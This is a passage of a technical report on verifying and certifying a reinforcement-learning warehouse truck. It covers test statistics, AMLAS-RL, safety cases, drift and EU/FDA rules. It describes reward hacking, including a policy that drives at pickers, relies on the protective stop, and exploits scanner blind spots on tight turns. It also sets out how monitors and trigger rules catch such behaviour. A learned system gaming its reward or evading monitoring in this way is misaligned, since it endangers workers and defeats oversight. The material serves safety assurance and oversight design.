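$$H \approx f + D\,m$$

where *m* is the share of demands that a working supervisor misses. The scanner in the earlier example misses one person in 100,000 because of their posture. At 0.18 demands an hour, that alone causes 1.8 harmful events per million hours, nearly twice the limit, even if the hardware never fails. If breakdowns use up half the limit, a working supervisor may miss only one demand in 360,000. The figure of one in 180,000 was therefore a fair warning, although it doesn't belong in the SIL table.

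The shields in the experiments are nowhere near a miss rate of one in 180,000. The best result in *SAGE* still left about one in 255 of the original collision steps, and the 20 clean runs in the traffic scenarios are far too few to show such a low rate. A supervisor with simple braking logic and a certified scanner should do much better than these shields, but its designers would have to demonstrate that.

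It is usually easier to reduce the demands. The table assumes that the supervisor's hardware never breaks.

| Situation | Demands per hour | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% random actions, one in 10,000 dangerous | 0.18 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0.5% random actions | 0.018 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.5% random actions and a lower top speed, so that one in 100,000 is dangerous | 0.0018 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 5% random actions as in the first row, and one in 100,000 of the policy's own choices is dangerous too | 0.52 | 1 in 520,000 |

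The last row adds the half-trained policy's own mistakes, which the original calculation omitted. The policy chooses 95% of the actions, so even if its choices are ten times safer than random ones, they produce about twice as many demands. While the policy is still poor, turning off random exploration therefore helps less than it appears to.

Training lasts only a few hundred hours, but that doesn't justify accepting a higher rate. At one event per million hours, 500 hours of training carry a one in 2,000 chance of hurting somebody. Raising the rate a hundredfold makes that about one in 20. The pickers on the floor would bear this risk for a truck that isn't in service yet, and the team has three safer places to train it.

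Unlike the other places, the real warehouse has real people in it, but the truck doesn't have to explore to learn about them. The sensors can record how pickers walk, stop, crouch and step out between racks while the old controller drives, and the team can add that behaviour to the simulator. The record will be incomplete because people who are used to a slow, predictable truck may react differently to a quicker one. The team can therefore start the new policy at low speed, behind the supervisor and with random actions switched off, and compare people's reactions with the simulated ones before raising the speed.

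## Verifying the trained component and building the safety case

Once the team has frozen a policy, someone has to show that the truck is safe enough to release. A tester can check the protective stop against its specification, sentence by sentence, but the learned controller has no specification, and its test results are mostly percentages.

### Testing without an answer key

In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, Clause 9 covers verification and validation of Class II components at usage levels A1 to C. The first difficulty it lists is the lack of a specification.

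The second, familiar from the hazard analysis, is that nobody can change or test one behaviour separately from the rest. Training that improves the truck's driving at blind corners may make it worse at the loading bay, so the team has to repeat every test after each round of training.

TR 5469 describes two ways forward. Engineers can analyse the model until people understand its behaviour, which would move it to Class I, or they can judge it indirectly from how the team built and tested it. Most of the clause concerns the indirect route. It ties the test data to the hazard analysis through four questions, applied here to the tight turn:

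| Question about the tests | What it means for the tight turn |
|---|---|
| Do they include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis? | Somebody stands on the inside of a turn |
| Do they include all reasonable variations of it? | Left and right turns; standing, crouching and seated people; empty, half and full loads; dry, dusty and wet floors |
| Are they numerous and diverse enough? | The team works out the number from the tolerable failure rate |
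| Do the results stay stable under small changes? | Moving the person five centimetres doesn't turn a stop into a collision |

The variations in the second row make 54 combinations. Combinatorial testing, a standard technique for ordinary software, can cover every pair of values, such as a crouching person on a wet floor, with nine well-chosen tests. Those nine can still miss a failure that occurs only with a crouching person, a wet floor and a full load together.

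The clause's suggested answers to these questions assume a test oracle, a reliable source of the correct result for each test. For a network that recognises people, a human can supply the correct result by looking at the picture. Clause 9.3.6 lists reinforcement learning among the techniques for which an oracle is hard to build. Whether the truck was right to brake depends on what happens over the next several seconds, and developers often choose reinforcement learning because nobody knows the best action.

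The clause offers two substitutes. One is back-to-back testing, in which engineers run a well-tested alternative on the same inputs and examine the differences. The truck's old controller takes corners wide, so this would flag the tight turn, but it would also flag every real improvement, and the engineers would have to judge each difference without an oracle. They can only compare single decisions in recorded situations, because after the first difference the two trucks would be in different places. A second learned policy is a worse reference. TR 5469 warns that systems trained on the same data will probably fail the first two questions together, and two policies trained on the same reward could both take the tight turn.

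The other substitute is to change the design so that the learned component no longer controls the risk, which moves the component to usage level C. Developers then have much less to demonstrate through testing.

Testers can also use a cruder oracle, since people can recognise an unsafe outcome without knowing the best action. "Stop before contact" gives a pass or fail for a whole run. Metamorphic testing, which the clause lists as a way to look for unstable results, compares two runs. If a person stands half a metre closer in the second run, the truck should not drive faster, and an engineer can check that without knowing the correct speed.

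### When a complete oracle exists

Verification is much easier with an oracle that supplies the correct outputs, as aircraft collision avoidance shows. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified systems that advise pilots to turn, climb or descend. Optimisation had already produced tables of the best advice for every listed situation. Full-scale tables need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, too much for current aircraft computers, so the researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce the tables.

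Because the table is the specification, the researchers could check the networks against every entry. The horizontal network gave the right advice for 99.65% of about 2.2 million entries, and the vertical network for 97.77% of about 36.5 million. The researchers put the entries the networks got wrong, roughly 800,000 for the vertical system, in a correction table that the aircraft computer checks before it uses the network. With these corrections, both systems match the original tables at every entry. The horizontal system takes up 4.76 mebibytes and the vertical one 222.83.

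That guarantee covers only the listed situations, and the system rounds anything in between to the nearest one. The tables also come from maximising a score. If the score were flawed, a network that matched the table perfectly would still give bad advice, so this kind of check cannot detect reward hacking. The truck's team has a harder problem, because no table lists the right action for every possible scanner reading.

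### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

Without an oracle, more of the evidence has to come from how the team worked. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that no certification method for machine-learning software existed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for building a safety case, which it defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use and environment.

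AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning. In 2025, researchers at the University of York, where AMLAS originated, adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*.

| Stage | Artefacts it produces | Where the team looks for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component | – |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements in a form the learning engineers can use | – |
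| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; training, internal test and verification plans | – |
| 4. Model learning | Development log, trained policy, internal test results | In the trained policy's behaviour |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | In scenarios chosen to expose it |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results, log of erroneous behaviour | In long sequences of behaviour |

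Each stage also adds a piece to the safety argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

In stage 1, the team uses descriptions of the system, its environment and the component to decide which safety requirements the component must meet. AMLAS assumes that the system's own requirements are correct and leaves this to be shown in the safety case for the whole system. In stage 2, engineers translate the allocated requirements and tell the reward designers which ones conflict with the task.

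AMLAS-RL differs most from AMLAS in Stage 3. Because a reinforcement learner generates its own data, the team prepares plans instead of the data sets a supervised learner needs. AMLAS assesses whether data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and AMLAS-RL applies the same criteria to the simulator and the training plan. The team checks whether the simulated sensors match the real ones, whether the simulator reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating environment, and whether the plan makes the learner revisit situations where it needs more practice.

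Developers write the training and internal test plans, while an independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from them. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who can see the verification data tend to work around particular samples instead of solving the general problem. A safety measure similarly loses its value once developers add it to the training reward.

In stage 4, the developers design the reward, record it in the development log, and train the policy. If they find reward hacking, a requirement may have been too vague to design a reward from. In stage 5, the independent team tests the policy with measures other than the reward, ideally in scenarios that could expose hacking. The stage 6 log covers sequences of states, since a learned habit may show only over a long stretch of driving. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* gives the example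 of a vehicle that earns a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could endanger its load.

AMLAS-RL specifies when to look for reward hacking, but it gives no procedure for constructing the scenarios and no criterion for having searched enough. None of the safety requirements in its case study forbids driving in reverse, so a reversing vehicle could pass every test. A team would have to bring its own search methods to stage 5, such as the attacker policies and planted loopholes from the work on reward design. The order of the stages is also awkward, because the reward influences which states the learner explores, but the team sets its data requirements in stage 3, before it designs the reward in stage 4. AMLAS-RL leaves this overlap to future work.

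### A simulated delivery vehicle

The case study in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* is a two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination in a simulator. Each mission places eight unsafe zones and one obstacle at random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. It has to meet three safety requirements:

- It reaches the destination with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
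- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

The developers trained the policy for 500 episodes and tested it on 1,000 missions. The verification team ran 500 general missions with random placement and 250 targeted ones that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to estimate how often the vehicle moves from one simplified state to another. The team put these estimates into a model checker, which calculated the likely outcome of a mission.

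| Measure | Internal tests | General verification | Targeted verification | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements in the general tests, but missed the first two when tested near the obstacle. The general tests could miss this because starting points were placed at random. If the arena were four metres square, points 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle would make up about 1% of the floor. About five of the 500 general missions would start there, too few to affect the averages. The same would be true of about five of the 500 training episodes, so the policy would have had little practice there. Model checking didn't help, because a small group of bad missions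 has little effect on a probability averaged over all missions.

The York researchers concluded that the vehicle had failed verification and that the team should return to stage 3. They suggested adding a shield if a later version passed but still crashed or entered unsafe zones at deployment.

### What the trials establish

Even the pass in the general tests is doubtful. The success rate was 60.8% over 500 missions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 65%, so the tests do not establish the required 60%. The interval is about 57% to 63% for the internal tests, and about 59% to 62% for the 5,000 model-checking trials if they are treated as a simple random sample. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, it would take about 14,300 missions for the whole interval to lie above 60%.

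The same arithmetic applies to the failure near the obstacle. On 250 missions, an observed rate of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 64%, and the drop from 60.8% could easily be chance. The targeted tests therefore don't establish whether the vehicle meets the first requirement, which is reason enough not to release it. For collisions, the range in general driving is about 4% to 8%, which is below the limit, but the range near the obstacle is about 5% to 12%, which extends above it.

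The second requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the study measured the average across missions. Suppose nine missions in ten spend 10 steps in unsafe zones and the tenth spends 65. The average is 15.5, almost exactly the reported figure, yet one mission in ten breaks the limit. Crashes can also lower the average, because a mission that ends early has less time to enter an unsafe zone. The verification team needed to count the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

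Every mission ends at the destination, in a collision or when the energy runs out, so the published figures imply that about a third of the general missions ran out of energy. Those missions lasted 250 steps, whereas successful ones had 161 units of energy left on average and so took about 89 steps. The vehicle may have been getting stuck. The policy's 48 inputs are all range readings, so it has no information about its remaining energy, and its training episodes could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy would. An assessor would want to replay the missions that ran out of energy before accepting any explanation.

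A Bayesian calculation gives a more direct measure of the uncertainty: the probability that the requirement holds. It updates a prior belief about the success rate with the test results. If all rates are equally likely before testing, 304 successes in 500 missions give a 64% probability that the vehicle's true success rate is at least 60%.

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies this to simulated landings. It requires a 95% probability that the controller lands safely at least 95% of the time. One controller succeeded in 95.7% of its tests, enough to clear a simple 95% pass mark, but the probability that it met the target was only 0.57. Another succeeded in 99% and met the requirement, with a probability of 0.96. Reward was a poor guide to safety in these tests. For one training method, reward generally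 rose, yet safe landings fell from 89.8% after two million training steps to 78.9% after four million, before recovering.

### Two formulas printed the wrong way round

The vehicle paper also contains two probable slips. It gives the reward at each step as

$$R_t = r_t - c_t$$

where *r*ₜ rewards progress towards the destination and *c*ₜ is a cost. The printed costs are −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative cost adds to the reward, so the formula pays the vehicle 10 points for crashing. The text describes these values as penalties, and the vehicle crashed on only 5% to 8% of missions, so the program that trained it almost certainly had the right sign.

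The model-checking properties have a similar problem. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, then requires

$$P(\text{state 2}) \ge 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{state 3}) \le 0.1$$

The conditions as printed would pass a vehicle that crashed on 60% of missions and arrived on 10%, while the vehicle in the study would fail both. The reported results fit the intended properties, so the two numbers were probably swapped. The internal collision rate of 7.56% is also odd, because 1,000 missions cannot produce 75.6 collisions.

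These mistakes don't overturn the study, but independent review exists to find them. A wrong sign in the reward would probably show up in the first test drive. A swapped property is more dangerous because a model checker can report success without any sign that it checked the wrong property. Hawkins and colleagues require a written justification that each formal property represents the original requirement, and a demonstration that the formal model is valid. A quick extra check is to run the model checker on a policy designed to drive into the obstacle and confirm that the policy fails verification.

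### How many hours without a failure

The vehicle is allowed to collide on one mission in ten, whereas the truck's SIL 2 safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, which requires a different approach to testing.

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim a rate below one in a million hours with 95% confidence, the team has to test for so long that a truck exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

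$$e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

| Claim | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for 100 trucks running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Less than one in a million hours (SIL 2) | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| Less than one in 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million | 34 years |

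A single failure raises the SIL 2 figure to about 4.7 million hours. *CUBICS* (2026) calls mileage alone an impractical way to demonstrate rare catastrophic failure rates for self-driving cars, and favours Bayesian methods that update confidence as evidence accumulates.

Bayesian methods reduce the amount of testing needed only if the team has earlier evidence to include. The formula in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* includes no such evidence and estimates the failure probability after *n* trials with *f* failures as (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A million failure-free trials give an estimate just below one in a million, but there is still a 37% chance that the true failure probability is higher than the estimate. The team needs the upper bound to be below one in a million, which again takes about three million failure-free trials.

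The choice of bound can matter more than the choice of philosophy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions, and acknowledges that it can greatly overestimate the failure probability. With this inequality, supporting a failure probability of at most one in a million takes about 1.5 trillion trials without a failure.

Searching for failures does not replace this work. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a counterexample proves failure is possible without showing how often it happens. Three failures in 1,000 random tests suggest a rate of 0.003, but they are compatible with rates from about 0.0006 to 0.009, so they don't prove that the program exceeds a limit of 0.001. The paper's method gives an interval that remains valid whenever testing stops. This matters because a team that checks after every trial and stops at the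 first good result is more likely to pass a bad policy.

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time on each of a hundred processors would simulate three million hours in 30 hours. TR 5469 calls for the team to verify and validate the simulator first. It has to suit the purpose, be able to reveal faults, run correct code and reproduce real measurements. If the simulated pickers always step aside, three million hours of simulation provide very little evidence about safety on the real floor.

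The team can also focus testing on dangerous events. TR 5469 suggests including rare, high-impact events in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. Suppose somebody steps out from behind a rack in front of a truck once in 1,000 hours. To keep these collisions below one in a million hours, the truck may hit at most one in 1,000 of these people, and 3,000 staged encounters without a collision support that limit at 95% confidence. The number of encounters needed depends on the assumed rate. If people step out ten times as often, the team needs 30,000. The result applies only to this event, and only if the staged encounters resemble the real ones.

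Moving the controller to usage level C reduces testing even further. The earlier estimate of one collision in 10 million hours assumed a controller that steers toward a person once in 100 hours, backed by an independent stop. Testing that estimate directly takes 30 million failure-free hours. Testing the controller's rate takes 300 hours without an event, or somewhat longer if a few occur, and engineers can assess the stop by established methods. However, the estimate holds only if the stop works as well in the situations the policy creates as it does elsewhere, and it works less well on the tight turn.

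### Building the argument

A safety case combines test results with an explanation of why they support the safety claim. Engineers often draw this explanation as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which divides a top claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Separate boxes show the context and assumptions.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out an early safety argument for reinforcement learning. They supported the claim that the system is acceptably safe with four others: its present configuration is safe, it can change its configuration safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. They left the supporting evidence for later work. Their system learns in service, which TR 5469's classification now allows only at usage level D.

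More complete examples have appeared since, though few concern reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues for a learned controller on a small robot car. They applied three AMLAS stages after the controller was finished, so the safety argument could not influence its design. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) presents a partial safety case, derived from a hazard analysis, for SimLingo, a learned system that drives from camera images and language.

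A tidy diagram can hide weak evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN shows how people structure an argument and offers little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient. It therefore helps to write next to each claim what would defeat it. For the truck at usage level C, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
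|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements cover everyone near a turning truck | Hazard analysis, including the two-metre requirement for the inside of a turn | A hazardous event that nobody listed |
| The policy steers at people less than once in 100 hours | 300 event-free hours in simulation with the supervisor disabled | Simulated people who behave better than real ones |
| Training did not favour a dangerous shortcut | Matching scanner and simulator counts; results of the search for exploits | An exploit unlike any of the planted ones |
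| The stop works in the situations the policy creates | SIL 2 assessment; staged encounters on the inside of turns | A blind spot that the policy has learned to use |
| Exploration endangered nobody | Records of where each training run took place; tests of the gate switch | A run on the warehouse floor that nobody recorded |

The third claim is the hardest to support, because all its evidence consists of searches that found nothing.

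Some researchers quantify their confidence in each claim of a safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its example, a component detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is this low because the sample is large, but the images may still not represent the road, so the method adds more uncertainty by hand.

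For the truck, that added doubt can outweigh everything the team measured. Suppose the truck completes three million failure-free hours in simulation, and the team is 99% sure that the simulator is accurate enough. If the simulator is wrong, the real truck might hit someone once in 1,000 hours. The remaining 1% of doubt then contributes an expected 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, ten times the SIL 2 limit. The team can reduce this figure with measurements on the real floor, but not with more hours in the same simulator.

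## Managing retraining and learning after release

All the evidence in the truck's safety case concerns one policy on one warehouse floor. If the policy changes, the 300 event-free hours in simulation and the 3,000 staged encounters are evidence only about the old controller. The introduction to TR 5469 warns that a continually improving model moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Clause 8.2 adds that such a system can deviate from its specification and may acquire entirely new functions.

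The introduction, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, also warns that continued learning reinforces whatever the model observes most often and can steer it away from rare but critical conditions. In the earlier example, somebody steps out from behind a rack once in 1,000 hours. If a truck keeps learning from its latest 500 hours of driving, there is a 61% chance (e^−0.5) that those hours contain no such event. Slowing down beside racks would then appear to take extra time without any benefit.

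Physical testing can't keep up with continuous change either. The fast simulator described earlier simulates 300 hours of driving in about 11 seconds, but 3,000 staged encounters at two minutes each take 100 hours on a real floor. A policy that updated every night would change four times before the tests ended.

### Frozen, retrained or still learning

The manufacturer can freeze the policy and monitor it, retrain it periodically and issue a new release, or let it keep learning in service. The table outlines how each choice could work for the truck.

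| | Frozen and monitored | Periodic retraining | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team verifies again | The safety case's assumptions about the floor, the people and the brakes | Everything, for each release | The limits on learning before release, then saved copies of the policy at set intervals |
| Who authorises a change | The site's safety manager, for changes to the floor or working hours | Someone independent of the training team, plus the outside assessor if the policy performs a safety function | The assessor approves the limits, but nobody approves individual updates |
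| How to go back | Switch to the old controller or a lower speed | Reinstall the last accepted release | Turn learning off and restore the last copy that passed |

TR 5469 calls updating software "a significant undertaking" and advises planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design. The team has to know when an update is safe to install and how to detect a failed one. They could install releases only while the truck is parked with the drive power off, and prevent it from starting if the installed files don't match the approved ones.

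If the team updated the scanner's software along with the policy, restoring only the old policy creates a combination nobody has tested. The team should therefore approve, store and restore the policy, sensor software, map and supervisor settings together. If the policy learns in service, the team should also clear its stored experience, or it may relearn the same unwanted behaviour when learning resumes.

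Going back to the last accepted version does not help if the warehouse has changed since the team accepted it. The truck must then use its old conventional controller or drive slowly enough to be safe under the new conditions.

### When the surroundings change

TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift means that the inputs in service differ from those in training. Changes in season, different lighting or a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage can cause it. For the truck, the cause might be pickers wearing bulky winter coats. An input monitor has a reasonable chance of detecting data drift.

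Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right output. In the document's example, a model estimates the smallest acceptable distance to an operator from a distance sensor. If someone speeds up the machine without giving the model this information, the right output for the same sensor reading changes. The definition in TR 5469 also includes a change in the distribution of inputs, but in this example the inputs stay the same. This case is more worrying because an input monitor would not detect the change.

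Worn tyres could make the truck unsafe even if its policy is frozen and supervised. At two metres per second, the truck needs 1.8 metres to stop. If wear reduces its braking by a quarter, it needs 2.2 metres, but it only has to detect someone on the inside of a turn at two metres. The wear does not change the scanner readings, and the supervisor's barrier function would be wrong because it uses the old braking figure. A monthly measurement of stopping distance at full load would find the problem.

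Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, often with more weight on recent data. If worn tyres cause the drift, replacing them would be better than retraining, because new tyres restore the conditions under which the team tested the rest of the system. Retraining makes more sense when the change is permanent, such as a new rack layout.

### Signs of trouble in service

Clause 9.5 recommends using a system's own incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety and adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. But incidents are too rare to be the only evidence. At the estimated rate of one collision in 10 million hours, a fleet of a hundred trucks running round the clock would have one about every 11 years. The team also needs to track something that happens more often, and protective stops are the obvious choice.

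Reward hacking can first appear in service even if the policy is frozen. Suppose a warehouse truck's policy was trained with simulated pickers who always stepped aside, so it learned to drive straight at them. Real pickers are slower to move at first, but they soon learn to get out of the way. Deliveries speed up, and the protective stop halts the truck if anyone stays in its path. The truck no longer uses the reward, but the team can still calculate it from the logs and compare it with other measurements, including some from ceiling cameras over a few corners, which don't depend on the truck's scanner.

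| Reward per hour | Protective stops | Clearance measured by the cameras | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Falls | The policy saves time by driving at people and relying on the stop |
| Rises | Fall | Falls | The policy passes people where the scanner misses them |
| Falls | Rise | Steady | Drift, such as a busier floor |

The middle row covers the tight turn. A manager who saw only the delivery times and the number of protective stops would probably think the team had done well.

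### A trigger rule for the truck

The safety case claims that the policy steers at people less than once in 100 hours, or ten times per 1,000 hours. Suppose acceptance tests found a rate of four, and each case triggers one protective stop. A fleet of ten trucks running round the clock completes 1,000 truck-hours about every four days. For each block of 1,000 hours, the rule could be:

- With seven stops or fewer, carry on.
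- With eight to eleven, replay every stop and find the cause.
- With twelve or more, switch the fleet to the old controller until somebody has found the cause.

If stops occur independently at an average of μ per block, the chance of at least *n* in a block is

$$P(N \ge n) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

| True rate per 1,000 hours | Chance of eight or more stops | Chance of twelve or more |
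|---|---|---|
| 4, as accepted | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10, the limit in the safety case | 78% | 30% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 98% |

If nothing were wrong, this rule would trigger four or five investigations a year and a switch to the old controller about once every 12 years. If the rate rose to ten, the rule would have a 95% chance of triggering an investigation within two blocks, or roughly eight days.

The total can hide a problem at a single corner. If the four expected stops are spread evenly over 40 corners, each corner should average 0.1 stops per block. Three stops at the same corner would be very suspicious, but the total might still be only seven. The team can add a rule to investigate any corner with three stops in a block. Across all 40 corners, this rule would give about one false alarm every two years.

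A busy warehouse doesn't excuse a high count in December, because the estimated collision rate depends on how often the protective stop has to act, whatever the reason. The team still needs the cameras because the rule can't detect the tight turn, which lowers the count.

### Self-evolving behaviour in European law

In Europe, the manufacturer also needs to know what the law allows. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. A correction in July 2023 changed the date from 14 January.

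One of the machinery regulation's lists covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes third-party assessment as compulsory for everything on this list. The manufacturer therefore has to involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. An ordinary scanner that detects people is on a different list, and its manufacturer can assess the scanner itself by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

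The regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, argues that the term includes models that stopped learning before release, because training is a form of evolution. The rules on risk assessment suggest that it covers only models that keep changing after release. They require the manufacturer to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when it goes on the market, which makes most sense if the behaviour evolves afterwards. This narrower reading seems better, but a manufacturer that uses a model that no longer learns for a safety function should ask a notified body before relying on this reading.

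The European Union allows machines to learn in service but forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A manufacturer would have to show that no update the machine could make would be dangerous, which in practice means setting fixed limits on what the learning component can make the machine do.

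Data on decisions made by software-based safety systems in such machines must remain available for a year, and the log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These records would help an investigator determine which policy was controlling the machine when someone was injured.

Retraining is legal, but it may need new approval. If a notified body has certified the truck's design through a type examination, the manufacturer must report every modification that may affect compliance, and each one needs an addition to the certificate. The certificate is valid for at most five years.

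A warehouse owner who retrains the truck can become its legal manufacturer. This happens if the original manufacturer did not plan the change, the change makes the truck more dangerous, and it requires either new protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. A retrained policy that takes tight turns would probably meet these conditions, since it needs a side sensor and new stopping logic. The owner would not become the manufacturer if a lower speed limit were enough to deal with the added risk.

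*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the January 2027 date and the term "self-evolving" unchanged. It took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on matters such as quality management and monitoring after sale. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

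Trade unions object to the wait. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record explaining why. They argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

The delay is a weak complaint, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Machinery would not have come under those rules any sooner if it had stayed under the Act. The content of the new requirements is a more serious worry, since the details are not settled. The missing definition of "self-evolving" also matters for the forklift. The duty to keep decision data applies to it from January 2027 only if its network counts as self-evolving, and a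 network frozen at the factory may not.

### Changes approved in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

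The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the acceptance criteria and how updates reach users. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates.

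The manufacturer of a warehouse truck could borrow the kind of plan used for medical devices. The plan might allow retraining for new rack layouts while keeping the reward function, sensors, top speed and supervisor fixed. Each release would have to pass the same simulated and staged tests. A new reward function would need separate approval because it could change the truck's behaviour everywhere.

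| | Frozen policy | Periodic retraining | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 (advice) | Allowed, if the component's class permits | Allowed, with each release verified again | Allowed at level D; the classification table's footnotes exclude it at levels A to C, while clause 8.2 asks only for very careful consideration there |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Allowed | Allowed, with additional approval where a change may affect compliance | Allowed only if the changes cannot create a hazardous situation |
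| FDA change control plan | Allowed, with no plan needed | Allowed without a new submission if the change is in the plan | Possible if the plan covers automatic updates and their tests |

The limits in such a plan need a fixed reference point. If each release may cause up to 5% more protective stops than the one before, the rate could be 63% higher after ten releases, even though every release passed. The truck's team should therefore compare each release with the version the assessor originally accepted.

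Testing each month's retrained policy on the same encounters also reintroduces the risk that a policy passes by luck. The plan should therefore require new encounters for every release, including some from incidents that the training team has not seen.

Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The Commission does not have to reflect that article in the machinery rules, so a truck manufacturer cannot assume the same flexibility will apply.

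## What the guidance leaves undecided

By the time the truck enters service, its team has set stopping rules for training, a limit on how often the policy may steer toward people, and a trigger for switching the fleet back to the old controller. The team had to invent nearly all of these numbers because the published guidance supplies hardly any. An assessor can find out how much is missing by checking, for each hazard, whether a document defines it, gives a method for dealing with it, sets a criterion for accepting the result, and works through an example.

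The table lists answers to these questions for TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 and the drafts of TS 22440. ISO sells the full text of PAS 8800 and offers a free preview. The standards bodies have published the scope and purpose of TS 22440. "Not public" marks questions that can't be answered from this material.

| Hazard and question | TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 | TS 22440 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: definition | A short description | A related term, "value alignment" | Not public |
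| Reward hacking: method | Two remedies | Five suggestions for value alignment | Not public |
| Reward hacking: criterion | None | Not public | Not public |
| Reward hacking: example | One sentence about a camera | None in the contents list | Not public |
| Unsafe exploration: definition | Two problems under one heading | Not public | Not public |
| Unsafe exploration: method | None | Not public | Not public |
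| Unsafe exploration: criterion | None | Not public | Not public |
| Unsafe exploration: example | Kinds of machine and software, without details | None in the contents list | Not public |

### One paragraph for each hazard

Clause 3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 defines 17 terms, but not reward hacking, exploration or reinforcement learning. The document does, however, also use the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard on AI terms.

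Clause 8 describes reward hacking as finding a way to "game" the reward function, which is dangerous if the result violates the assumptions and constraints of the real situation. An assessor needs a written list of those assumptions to apply this description to the tight turn, and a team that wrote only a reward function does not have one.

The subclause on exploration uses one heading for both the danger of exploring and the gaps in learning that result from forbidding it. A developer who claims to have "addressed safe exploration" may therefore have reduced one problem and made the other worse.

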